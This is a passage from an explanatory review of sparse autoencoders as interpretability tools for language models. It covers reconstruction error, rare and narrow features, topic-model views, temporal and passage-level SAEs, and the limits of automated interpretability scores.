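Here *R(h)* is the expected loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to the recorded features. The term ε is the average gap between the original model's loss on a text and its loss with the unrestricted SAE. The term η is the share of new texts that need an unrecorded feature, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on one text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate these quantities from held-out text and add margins for sampling error.

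They count the certificate as informative if the bound is below the loss from uniform guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 8.3 bits, the actual loss was 5.9 bits, and the loss from uniform guessing was 18.0 bits. The bound was also informative for GPT-2 Small, but for Llama 3 8B it was informative only from layer 20 onwards. With the SAE at layer 4 of Llama, the model's top prediction matched the original model's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The test may have caused some of this damage, because it kept a fixed number of the strongest features regardless of the rule the SAE normally uses.

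Beating a uniform guess is a weak standard, and the certificate doesn't cover individual features, but one side result bears directly on lost detail. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal calibrated on 280,000 tokens, the recorded features for Llama omitted about 2% of the dictionary, and 25% of new texts would have used at least one missing feature. With 2.24 million tokens, that share fell to 0.3%. The average loss with the restricted SAE was almost the same in both cases, so disabling features that a quarter of the texts would have used had almost no effect on it.

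### Rare features add little variance

Squared error is also insensitive to rare features. How much a feature adds to the total variance depends on how far it moves the activation and how often. A detail that moves the activation by a vector whose squared length is 5% of the total variance, but only on one token in fifty, contributes about 0.1% of the variance. If the Gemma SAE represented this detail and then lost it completely, variance explained would fall from 0.750 to 0.749. The 25% of variance that the SAE already misses could include about 250 such details.

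In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show this happening with artificial data whose true features they knew. They made activations of 100 numbers each by adding vectors from a list of 3,200 true features, with 20 active on average. The most common features appeared in one sample in 16, and the rarest in one in 300,000. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, to match the number of true features and the average number active.

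All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. Features that appear in fewer than one sample in a thousand make up 58% of the true features but contribute less than 2% of the variance, so an SAE could miss most of the true features and still explain almost as much of the variance.

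Rarity wasn't the only reason SAEs missed features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token, recovered only 3 while explaining about 67% of the variance. This task may be harder than the one SAEs face in a real language model, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with one another much more than 80 in Gemma's 2,304.

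On real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown, ordinary SAEs explained 85% of the variance, while baselines that tied the feature directions or firing patterns to random values explained 79%. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs often reconstructed the activations of transformers with random weights about as well as those of trained ones. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction without finding meaningful features, even when the model has learned none.

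Squared error measures overall closeness precisely and remains useful for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked several SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B and found that squared error separated them more clearly and steadily than any other quality metric in SAEBench. *SAEBench* treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

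### When one direction dominates

Variance explained can also be high because one part of the activation is very large and easy to reconstruct. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

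Let *w*₁ be PC1's share of the variance and *U* the unexplained share. The total is a weighted average of the error along PC1 and the error in everything else:

$$U_{total} = w_1\,U_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,U_{rest}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and *U*_rest is about 1/(1 − *w*₁) times the reported error. If PC1 has 90% of the variance and an SAE misses 30% of the rest, the reported error is only 3%. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

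Massive activations use up features as well. On the affected tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active features had directions at least slightly aligned with PC1, leaving about one for anything else. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models they tested.

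For a typical SAE in the original Gemma Scope, the error outside PC1 is at most about 1.05 times the reported error, so the 0.75 in the Gemma example is not much inflated. For a typical SAE in Gemma Scope 2, the ratio is 2.1, so a reported error of 10% would correspond to about 21% outside PC1.

### What is in the error?

Some researchers call the part of the activations that SAEs miss "dark matter", although the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that papers use the term for several different quantities. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector, **x** − **x̂**, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps to predict the error from the original activation, using 150,000 tokens of general text, and tested them on another 97,000.

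If the model represents the destination along a separate direction and the SAE has no feature for it, that part of the activation ends up in the error on every token. A linear map can predict this part of the error by picking out the direction. Details that the SAE consistently omits should therefore appear in the linearly predictable part of the error, provided the model represents them as directions.

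Much of the error was predictable. Across models, layers and SAEs, a linear map explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, but only 15% to 72% of the variation in the whole error vector. Engels and colleagues also checked whether the map was merely undoing shrinkage, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

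Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error. As the SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, its share of the total variance stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and fell somewhat at other layers. The additional features that the wider SAEs learned must therefore have reduced mostly the linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them.

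To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16k SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the predicted direction but modest. They also tried a slower method of choosing each token's active features from the same dictionary. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

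The nonlinear part of the error contains information the model uses, not just noise. When Engels and colleagues added it back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to its size, as they did for the linear part. It is not known whether that information includes names and dates. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so these errors are concentrated in particular places in a text.

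When an SAE has no feature for a detail, part of that detail can end up in another feature instead of in the reconstruction error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a model in which a "labrador" feature can be active only when a "dog" feature is. If the SAE has a feature for dogs and none for labradors, the best possible dictionary blends some of the labrador direction into the dog feature.

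To see why, suppose the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular and one unit long, a fifth of the dogs are labradors, and the dog feature always fires at strength 1. If the feature's direction is purely "dog", the squared error is 1 on labradors and 0 on other dogs, for an average of 0.2. Adding 0.2 of the labrador direction changes the errors to 0.64 and 0.04, for an average of 0.16. The reconstruction has improved, but it now includes the same amount of the labrador direction for every dog, and the code still doesn't identify the breed.

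### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than adding random errors of the same size. He called the reconstruction errors pathological. The result suggested that SAEs were disproportionately losing the information the model depends on.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attribute much of the gap to Gurnee's choice of random errors. Those errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the direction of the difference between two activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. Errors in these directions usually changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's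 errors did, although the match varied considerably by layer.

On this evidence, SAE errors do about as much damage as moving the activation the same distance along the difference between two real texts' activations. They are therefore harmful, but not unusually so for their size. Fine-grained details would also have to lie along the directions in which real texts differ.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by moving one activation step by step towards a target and recording when the model's output changed fastest. This happened after 41.1 steps on average when the target was another real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. The paper interprets the small delay for reconstructions as a sign that they lose some information.

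### Does the error ever reach zero?

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

*C* is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The formula predicts that 19% of the variance remains unexplained at *C* = 0.001 and about 15% at *C* = 1, where training the SAE takes as much compute as pretraining GPT-4. Halving the second term takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute, and the first term, 0.09, stays the same however large the SAE becomes.

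They fitted a second formula to SAEs that they had trained until the error stopped falling. In that one, the constant depends on the number of active features, *k*:

$$L_{\infty}(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k)$$

This gives a floor of 20% for 32 active features and 17% for 256, even with an unlimited number of features to choose from. Both floors are extrapolated well beyond the SAEs that anyone has trained, so the exact values are unreliable. But including a constant substantially improved both fits.

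Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant. They suggest that the activations may have structure of a kind SAEs don't capture or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. If the permanent error is noise, no details are lost, but if it's structure, SAEs of this design might never capture some details. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the origin of the constant as unresolved. The survey adds that curved representations need more features for a finer approximation, but that curvature alone needn't leave a permanent error.

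### What would a small error guarantee?

Suppose two texts differ in a single detail and their activations are a distance *d* apart. By the same half-distance rule that applied to SIPIT, if both errors are less than *d*/2, someone who has both activations can tell which reconstruction belongs to which text. The Gemma SAE's errors are typically about 60 units, so the rule guarantees this only for details that move the activation by more than about 120 units. The whole activation is about 149 units long. Swapping Leeds and Hull would presumably move the activation at the full stop by much less than 120 units.

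A detail can also survive a large error, because the SAE may make nearly the same error on both texts. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the two errors. Then:

$$\hat{x}_1 - \hat{x}_2 = (x_1 - x_2) - (e_1 - e_2)$$

If the reconstruction errors for two inputs are identical, they cancel, even if each is 60 units long, and the reconstructions differ exactly as much as the activations do. But if the activations differ by only 4 units, two errors of 2 units each can make the reconstructions identical if they point in opposite directions.

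Whether the code keeps Maria's destination therefore depends on how the error changes when we swap Leeds and Hull. We can measure this with paired sentences, but not with an average over unrelated texts. The linear maps that Engels and colleagues fitted would give a first estimate without new training, because applying such a map to *x*₁ − *x*₂ predicts how much of the difference the SAE removes.

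## Do the features stand for topics, for specific things or for single words?

An SAE could represent the activation at "Hull" with a feature for medical appointments, a feature for the city of Hull, or a feature for capitalised words after "to". Researchers have described SAE features in all three ways. If features stand for topics, replacing Hull with York should hardly change the code anywhere in the sentence. If they stand for specific things, a different feature should turn on at the city's name and ideally at the full stop too. If they stand for words and surface patterns, the code should change at the name, because the word itself has changed, but the code at the full stop might show little more than that the sentence has ended.

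### Deriving an SAE from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, make the most formal case for topics. They derive the SAE's training loss from Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a topic model from 2003. LDA treats a document as if someone had written it like this:

1. Choose a mix of topics, θ, such as 70% medicine and 30% travel.
2. Choose how many words to write.
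3. For each word, pick a topic at random in proportion to θ, then pick a word from that topic's vocabulary.

Girrbach and Akata keep this recipe but build the document out of vectors instead of words. Each contribution has a direction *w*, drawn from close to the chosen topic's average direction, and a random positive strength *g*. The document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, is the sum of the contributions plus noise:

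$$D = \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n w_n + \varepsilon$$

Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions that turn this into an SAE. First, they assume that every contribution from a topic points exactly along the topic's average direction, so contributions from the same topic add up. If *a*ₖ is the total strength of topic *k* and the columns of a matrix *W* are the topic directions, then *D* = *Wa* + ε, which is an SAE's decoder without the constant offset. Second, they assume that a document has very many contributions, each very small, so that the totals vary smoothly. Third, they assume that the topics' strengths are independent of one another once the mix is fixed.

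The most probable strengths for a given embedding are then the ones that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D - Wa \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k$$

The squared error comes from the noise, which is Gaussian with variance σ². The L1 term comes from assuming that the total strength follows an exponential distribution with rate β and that all topic mixes are equally likely in advance. Multiplying both terms by 2σ² gives the loss of a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty of weight λ = 2σ²β. A similar argument, with the number of active topics fixed, covers TopK SAEs.

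The total strength follows a Gamma distribution with shape parameter κ. Girrbach and Akata set κ to 1 to get the L1 penalty, but the strengths match the document's topic mix closely only when κ is large. This problem looks fixable, because if each topic's strength has its own exponential distribution, the penalty is the same and κ equals the number of features, which is large.

A bigger difficulty is that the algebra doesn't require the columns of *W* to be topics. The derivation works for any data made of recurring directions added together with noise. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classic example. In 1996, Olshausen and Field fitted a sparse linear model to natural images and got filters like those in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular angles rather than to anything like a topic. The derivation explains how an SAE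 can find topics in data made of topics, but we have to look at the features to know whether they are topics.

### Do the topics make sense?

Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings of news, reviews and tweets from five collections. They estimated which words go with each feature, then merged features with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. They used a language model to evaluate the topics. In the intruder test, they gave it five of a topic's top 20 words mixed with one word from another topic, and it had to pick out the word that didn't belong. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The model also rated how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together, on a scale from 0 to 100.

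| Number of topics | Intruders found, SAE | Intruders found, best of eight rivals | Rating, SAE | Rating, best of eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 | 70 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 | 60 |

The SAE topics were also the most coherent on three collections of images. This is a good result for anyone sorting a large archive by subject.

It is weaker evidence about what individual features stand for. Girrbach and Akata removed function words such as "the", then drew the word lists from the 5,000 most frequent remaining words in each collection. If a feature fired only on the surname Okafor, its list could contain only common words that tend to appear in the same documents. Girrbach and Akata then merged an average of 6 to 61 features into each topic. This method will produce themes even if some of the features are much narrower.

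The topics also fitted individual documents less well than their coherence suggests. When the judge saw a document with one of its active topics, it called the topic relevant only 38% of the time, though this was still higher than the best rival method's 29%. The SAE's figure rose from 34% with 50 topics to 44% with 500, so finer topics described the documents better. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, which an SAE may pick up alongside the themes.

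### Averaging favors what tokens share

Gemma Scope's SAEs encode single-token activations, in which different things stand out than in an average over many tokens. If every activation in a 128-token passage has the same "medical" component, and one activation also has a "Hull" component of equal length, the two components matter equally to the squared error at that token. In the average of all 128 activations, the medical component keeps its full length, but the Hull component shrinks to 1/128 of its length. Its squared length, which matters to the loss, falls to 1/16,384.

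Representing a long text with one vector will tend to favor whatever its tokens have in common, even though a document embedding needn't be a plain average and attention can copy information about Hull to later tokens. This is a good reason to expect features that stand for topics in Girrbach and Akata's data, and to avoid assuming the same of Gemma Scope.

In a shorter text, a single word makes up a larger share of the whole. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, with 12,288 features and 32 active per sentence. GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature based on the sentences that activated it most strongly. One feature fires on sentences containing the number 21, including one about a player's uniform and one about a count of deaths. Another fires on sentences about the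 punk band the Ramones. The SAE therefore has features for an exact number and a specific entity, even though its input is a single vector for the whole sentence. The median feature fires on about one sentence in 100,000, or roughly 38 of the 3.8 million, which also suggests that the features are narrow.

Other features seem to follow the spelling. One responds to both the Rosetta software and Rosemont Elementary School. Another responds to "Ajax" whether it names a Dutch football club, a British warship or a hero of the Trojan War. Someone who saw only that this feature was active would know the name but not who or what it referred to. Shin and Kim selected these examples and labelled only features whose directions had little in common with the others, so we can't tell from the examples how common either kind is.

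### Narrow features in Gemma Scope

Single-token SAEs have some very narrow features too. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained language models to write labels for SAE features. Their published examples from Gemma Scope include these:

| Model and layer | What the feature responds to, according to its label |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 12 | PHP code that hashes and checks passwords with the bcrypt algorithm |
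| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | specifications of Bluetooth Low Energy |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 37 | nuclear physics and the nuclear shell model |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | "Further," introducing another point in academic writing |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | reassurance that a medical condition is normal or harmless |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 34 | mentions of someone's sense of humor |

A feature can be narrower than its usual label suggests. Neuronpedia labeled one feature at layer 31 of the 9B model as coding syntax and web development, while He and colleagues labeled it as the Dart programming language and its core library. A sample text written from Neuronpedia's label didn't activate the feature, but one written from the Dart label activated it at 135.5, above the highest value in Neuronpedia's records, 80.6.

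However, the training method may exaggerate how narrow the features are. He and colleagues generated six candidate labels for a feature, had another model write four texts for each label, and rewarded the label whose texts produced the strongest activation. A label that describes the strongest trigger will score higher than one that describes everything the feature responds to. They observed this trade-off when they selected from more candidates, which made the labels better at triggering features but worse at describing the features' effect on what the model writes.

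Even if we accept the labels, most of them describe narrow subjects or phrases, not individual things. A reader could learn from the bcrypt feature that some code hashes passwords with bcrypt, but not whose passwords they are or which application the code belongs to. The feature falls between a topic and an entity on the scale from topic to relation in the sentence about Maria. A feature for "rescheduled hospital appointments in northern England" would be just as narrow but would still leave out Maria, the date and the direction of the move.

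### Too specific to be units of meaning?

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses the narrowness of features in a philosophical argument about meaning. He argues that SAE features could not be the basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words, as they would be if "king" consisted of *royal*, *masculine* and *leader*.

An SAE can reconstruct activations from reusable parts that aren't units of meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be interchangeable, and a stock of them could rebuild every word, but a strip that occurs in forty words doesn't carry a meaning those words share. The same point applies to the topic-model derivation.

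Grindrod took a random sample of 25 feature labels from Gemma Scope's 16k SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, five from each of five layers. They include salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries, the "namespace" keyword in code, video compression standards, and pilot credentials. He concludes that such features are too specific to be building blocks, and that we should treat them as meaningful units on a par with words. Bigger dictionaries make features even more specific, because a larger SAE may replace separate features for colors and shapes with features for "blue square" and "red circle", a form of feature splitting.

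Grindrod's sample is small but random, so it is more informative about the typical feature than chosen examples are. Features that are too specific to be units of meaning can still be too general to identify the details of a text. None of the 25 labels refers to a particular person, place, organisation, date or number. If 11% of features stood for such things, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The sample is therefore compatible with any share from zero to about 11%, or up to about 1,800 features in a 16k SAE. But it is unlikely that most features stand for individual things, at least as their labels describe them.

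The features may also differ by layer. At layer 0, four of the five labels are close to single words or things: salt, roofs, bonuses and air conditioning. At layer 25, the last layer, all five are subject areas, such as military campaigns or aviation regulations. Five labels per layer are too few to establish a trend, but this one is plausible because the model has done little by layer 0 to combine each token with its context.

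Grindrod also examines how features combine on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* whose narrator finds himself "growing grim". Four features contribute noticeably in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. They respond to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose the example because so few features fired. Two of the four describe the word's form, and none describes the narrator's mood, which the model could not yet represent because "grim" comes next.

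### Why training on single tokens favors words

Bhalla and colleagues think many SAE features are superficial. One of their examples is a feature in the 16k Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on "The" at the start of a sentence. They also searched the feature labels of a public Matryoshka SAE trained on layer 12 of the same model and listed nearly 60 features that respond to "the". That is a lot of features for one uninformative word, but it is less than 0.2% of the SAE's 32,000 or so features, so the list doesn't prove that most of them are superficial.

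They blame the training objective. An ordinary SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, and each token's term depends only on its own activation, so shuffling all the activations in the training data across thousands of documents would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore favors features that explain how the current activation differs from the average, with no added benefit for using the same feature throughout a passage on one subject. Much of that difference comes from the current word and its grammatical role.

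The sparsity penalty may add to the problem. Suppose the activation at "the" in a biology textbook is the sum of a "the" direction and a "biology" direction. Two separate features could reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature that points along the sum could do so with a penalty of λ. "The" is so common that this combined feature would fire often enough to justify including it in the dictionary, and the same might be true of features for "the" in legal or sports writing. This could produce dozens of features for the same word. Each would still carry some information about the subject of the text, which a label like "the word 'the'" omits.

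### Rewarding features that persist

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE tries to change this balance. It assumes that a text's subject stays roughly constant from one token to the next while its grammar fluctuates. The features form two groups, with 20% designated as high-level and 80% as low-level. The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the low-level features help with what is left. An extra loss applies to the high-level features only:

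$$L_{contrast} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{s(z_t^{i},\,z_{t-1}^{i})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{i},\,z_{t-1}^{j})}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ at time *t* is the high-level code for a token in example *i*, and *s* is cosine similarity. The loss falls when the code resembles the code for the previous token in the same text more than it resembles codes from the other examples in the batch. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the loss by giving every token the same high-level code. (The full loss adds a mirror-image term that swaps the roles of the two tokens.)

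The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160m, with 16k features and an average of 20 active. They then trained linear probes on the codes for exam questions to predict the subject of the question a token came from (semantics), which question it was (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on subject and context, and little or no worse on part of speech.

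Variations on the Pythia model show how much depends on the loss. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for probes that use five features:

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pull neighboring codes together, without comparing other texts | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
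| Make half the features high-level instead of 20% | +2 | +9 | −8 |

With the same model and text, comparing more distant tokens makes the SAE better at tracking the passage and worse at grammar. The experimenter therefore partly chooses what the features stand for.

Reconstruction quality and automated interpretability scores barely differ between dictionaries that put more weight on themes and those that put more weight on words. On Gemma 2 2B, the Temporal SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE both explained 75% of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE explained 76%. All three had an average automated interpretability score of 0.83.

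Temporal SAEs could in principle recover specific content as well as themes. Once the model has read where Maria's appointment moved, that detail stays the same for the rest of the passage and distinguishes it from other passages, so a feature for it could lower the contrastive loss. Identifying which question a token came from also requires finer distinctions than identifying its subject, since many questions share a subject. But the probes for that test were trained on other tokens from the same questions, so anything distinctive about a question, including its general theme, could have helped.

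The Temporal SAE's published labels describe themes. When Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts, its strongest features switched cleanly from one text to the next. One feature for a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* was labelled "Historical literature and academic writing", and one for the *Bhagavad Gita* was labelled "Worship and spiritual practices". A reader couldn't identify either book from its label. In these examples, making the features less tied to individual words moved them towards genre and subject.

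### Encoding a passage at a time

In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, went further and gave each sparse code a whole passage to describe. They worked with layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using SAEs with 65,536 features and an average of 128 active. Each input is the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs that average. Their Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the average of the neighboring chunk in the same document, which the model processed separately. Writing μ for a chunk's average and *ŷ*(μ) for the SAE's output, its main loss for neighboring chunks *A* and *B* is

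$$L_{cross} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\right)$$

A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

Cross-Chunk training rewards a detail only if it helps to predict the next passage. In a long letter about Maria's care, "medical appointments" would help throughout. "Hull" would help if the next paragraph gave directions to the hospital there, and "14 March" might never come up again. This objective is close to that of a topic model, although Wang and colleagues describe their goal as finding meaningful features.

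A feature counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable concept or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. In random samples of 1,000 features from each SAE, 17.2% met this test for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. The features that failed didn't necessarily track surface patterns, since a feature with no discernible pattern would also fail.

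A feature can fail the test and still capture detail. One that fired only on the word "Hull" might well fail, because a fixed word would be enough to explain it, but it would preserve the name of the city, which a high-level feature for hospital visits would not. The criticisms that SAEs are superficial and that they are vague are partly about different features, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

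Another test used SAE codes to match pairs of passages that came from the same document but had few words in common. The correct partner was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best single-token method. This suggests that Cross-Chunk codes track subject matter even when the wording changes. The test provides little evidence about whether they capture names and numbers, because passages that repeated the same names and numbers would have had more words in common.

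### Does a "reasoning" feature respond to reasoning?

Features that seem to detect a kind of thinking are a good test of whether SAEs respond to words alone. A language model working through a problem often abandons one approach and tries another, and it tends to mark this backtracking with words such as "wait". A feature that fires at these moments could represent backtracking or just the word.

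Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example they credit to Ma and colleagues (2026), who studied reasoning features in SAEs. A feature for backtracking should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another," even though that sentence doesn't contain the word "wait." It should not fire on "Please wait by the entrance," which involves no backtracking. But the feature Wang and colleagues show fires on "wait" both when a model is backtracking and when no reasoning is going on.

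A feature that relies on cue words can fire wrongly when they are added to ordinary text, and can fail to fire on real reasoning when they are removed. Wang and colleagues tested for the second error on a larger scale. With the cue words gone, the Mean-Chunk SAE still detected 66% of the cases of backtracking, while the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs each detected less than 5%.

This is the strongest evidence here that single-token features can depend on particular words while appearing to represent something more abstract. Rewarding agreement between neighboring tokens didn't prevent this. The experiment used Qwen, and backtracking may be unusual in having such reliable cue words, so the figures may not carry over to Gemma Scope or to ordinary facts in a text. But the same doubt applies to any feature whose label is more abstract than the words that activate it. A feature labelled "changes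 of plan" might respond to the words "had moved" in Maria's sentence and miss "the clinic will now see her in Hull".

### How far do the three views conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different things:

| Study | What one code describes | What the SAE has to produce | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and Akata | a document or an image | the same embedding | themes |
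| Shin and Kim | a sentence | the same embedding | themes, names, a number, shared spellings |
| He and colleagues | one token | the same activation | narrow subjects and phrases |
| Bhalla and colleagues | one token | the same activation, with a reward for persistence | themes in one group, more word-like features in the other |
| Wang and colleagues | 32 to 512 tokens | the passage's average, its neighbor's, or both | more high-level concepts |

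A single dictionary can also contain several kinds of feature. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used the data to determine how long each feature should last. They first examined ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia. After a feature fired, later activations stayed more aligned with its direction than usual, and the effect lasted longer in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. Some context therefore persists along the directions of ordinary features, even though the SAE encodes each token separately.

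Their own SAE gives each feature a memory. If *a* is the feature's new activation at a token and *h* is its running state, then

$$h_t = \gamma\,h_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,a_t$$

The SAE learns a separate γ for every feature and reconstructs the activation from the running states. With γ near 0, a feature describes only the current token. With γ = 0.99, half of its state remains after about 69 tokens. Because γ is learned, a feature acquires a long memory only if that improves the reconstruction.

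The SAE was trained for reconstruction and could retain information from earlier in the text, but it learned mostly fast, short-lived features and a small number of slow ones. Luo and colleagues took the slowest 1%, about 160 features, and found that a linear probe on them could predict the current subject nearly as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels.

The strongest general claims on each side are therefore hard to defend. Girrbach and Akata's argument that SAE features are thematic fits document embeddings well, but it doesn't fit dozens of features for "the", or a dictionary in which most features stay active for only a few tokens. Bhalla and colleagues' complaint about shallow features is fair for many of them, but the dictionaries of single-token SAEs contain a feature for the nuclear shell model as well as features for "the". How common each kind is remains an open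 question. Nobody appears to have sorted a large random sample of Gemma Scope features into topics, individual things and words, layer by layer.

Even a complete count would not show whether the features preserve the destination in the sentence about Maria's appointment. A fast feature for "Hull" would be active where the name occurs, and a slow feature for medical appointments would still be active at the full stop. Preserving the destination until then requires a feature, or a combination of features, that is as specific as the fast one and lasts as long as the slow one. Slow features can preserve more than the subject of a text. In a case study by Luo and colleagues, they kept a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a text to hijack the model reading it) detectable over long contexts. But this does not show that they can preserve the name of a city, because a monitor can detect an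 injection without recovering its exact content.

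## Do interpretability scores test whether a feature tracks a detail?

Most of what people know about individual features comes from their labels. A label is good evidence that a feature tracks Hull, and not places or appointments in general, only if someone has tested the label on texts that distinguish these possibilities, and the standard test rarely includes such texts.

### How a feature gets its label and score

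Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version of the procedure on 200 random features from each SAE:

1. Run the model and the SAE on a large body of text, and collect up to 15 passages on which the feature fires most strongly.
2. Give these to a language model (here GPT-4o-mini), which writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Assemble 100 test passages. The feature fires on 50 of them, at various strengths, and the other 50 are random passages on which it doesn't fire.
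4. Give the description and the test passages to a second copy of the language model, which predicts where the feature fires.

The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's version the same way. If the second model correctly identifies 45 of the 50 firing passages and 40 of the 50 random ones, the score is 85/100, or 0.85. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

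The score is repeatable. Chanin ran it five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k features and got an average of 0.839, with so little variation that a gap of 0.016 between two SAEs would probably reflect a real difference. It is harder to know whether a higher score means a better SAE. Chanin checked other metrics on artificial activations whose true features were known, but this one can't be checked that way because the judge needs real text to read.

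### The distractors are too easy

Suppose a feature fires only on texts about medical appointments in Hull, and the language model labels it "medical scheduling". The table uses invented numbers to show how well an ideal judge would do with this label and with a more exact one.

| Test passages | Does the feature fire? | Correct with "medical scheduling" | Correct with "medical appointments in Hull" |
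|---|---|---|---|
| 50 about appointments in Hull | yes | 50 | 50 |
| 50 random passages | no | 50 | 50 |
| 50 copies of the Hull passages with another city | no | 0 | 50 |
| **Score with random distractors** | | **100%** | **100%** |
| **Score with near-miss distractors** | | **50%** | **100%** |

Random distractors rarely reveal that the label is too vague. If one passage in a thousand concerns medical scheduling, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 random passages does (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Yet if only one in 200 texts about medical scheduling involves an appointment in Hull, a person who trusts the label will be wrong about the feature on the other 99.5%.

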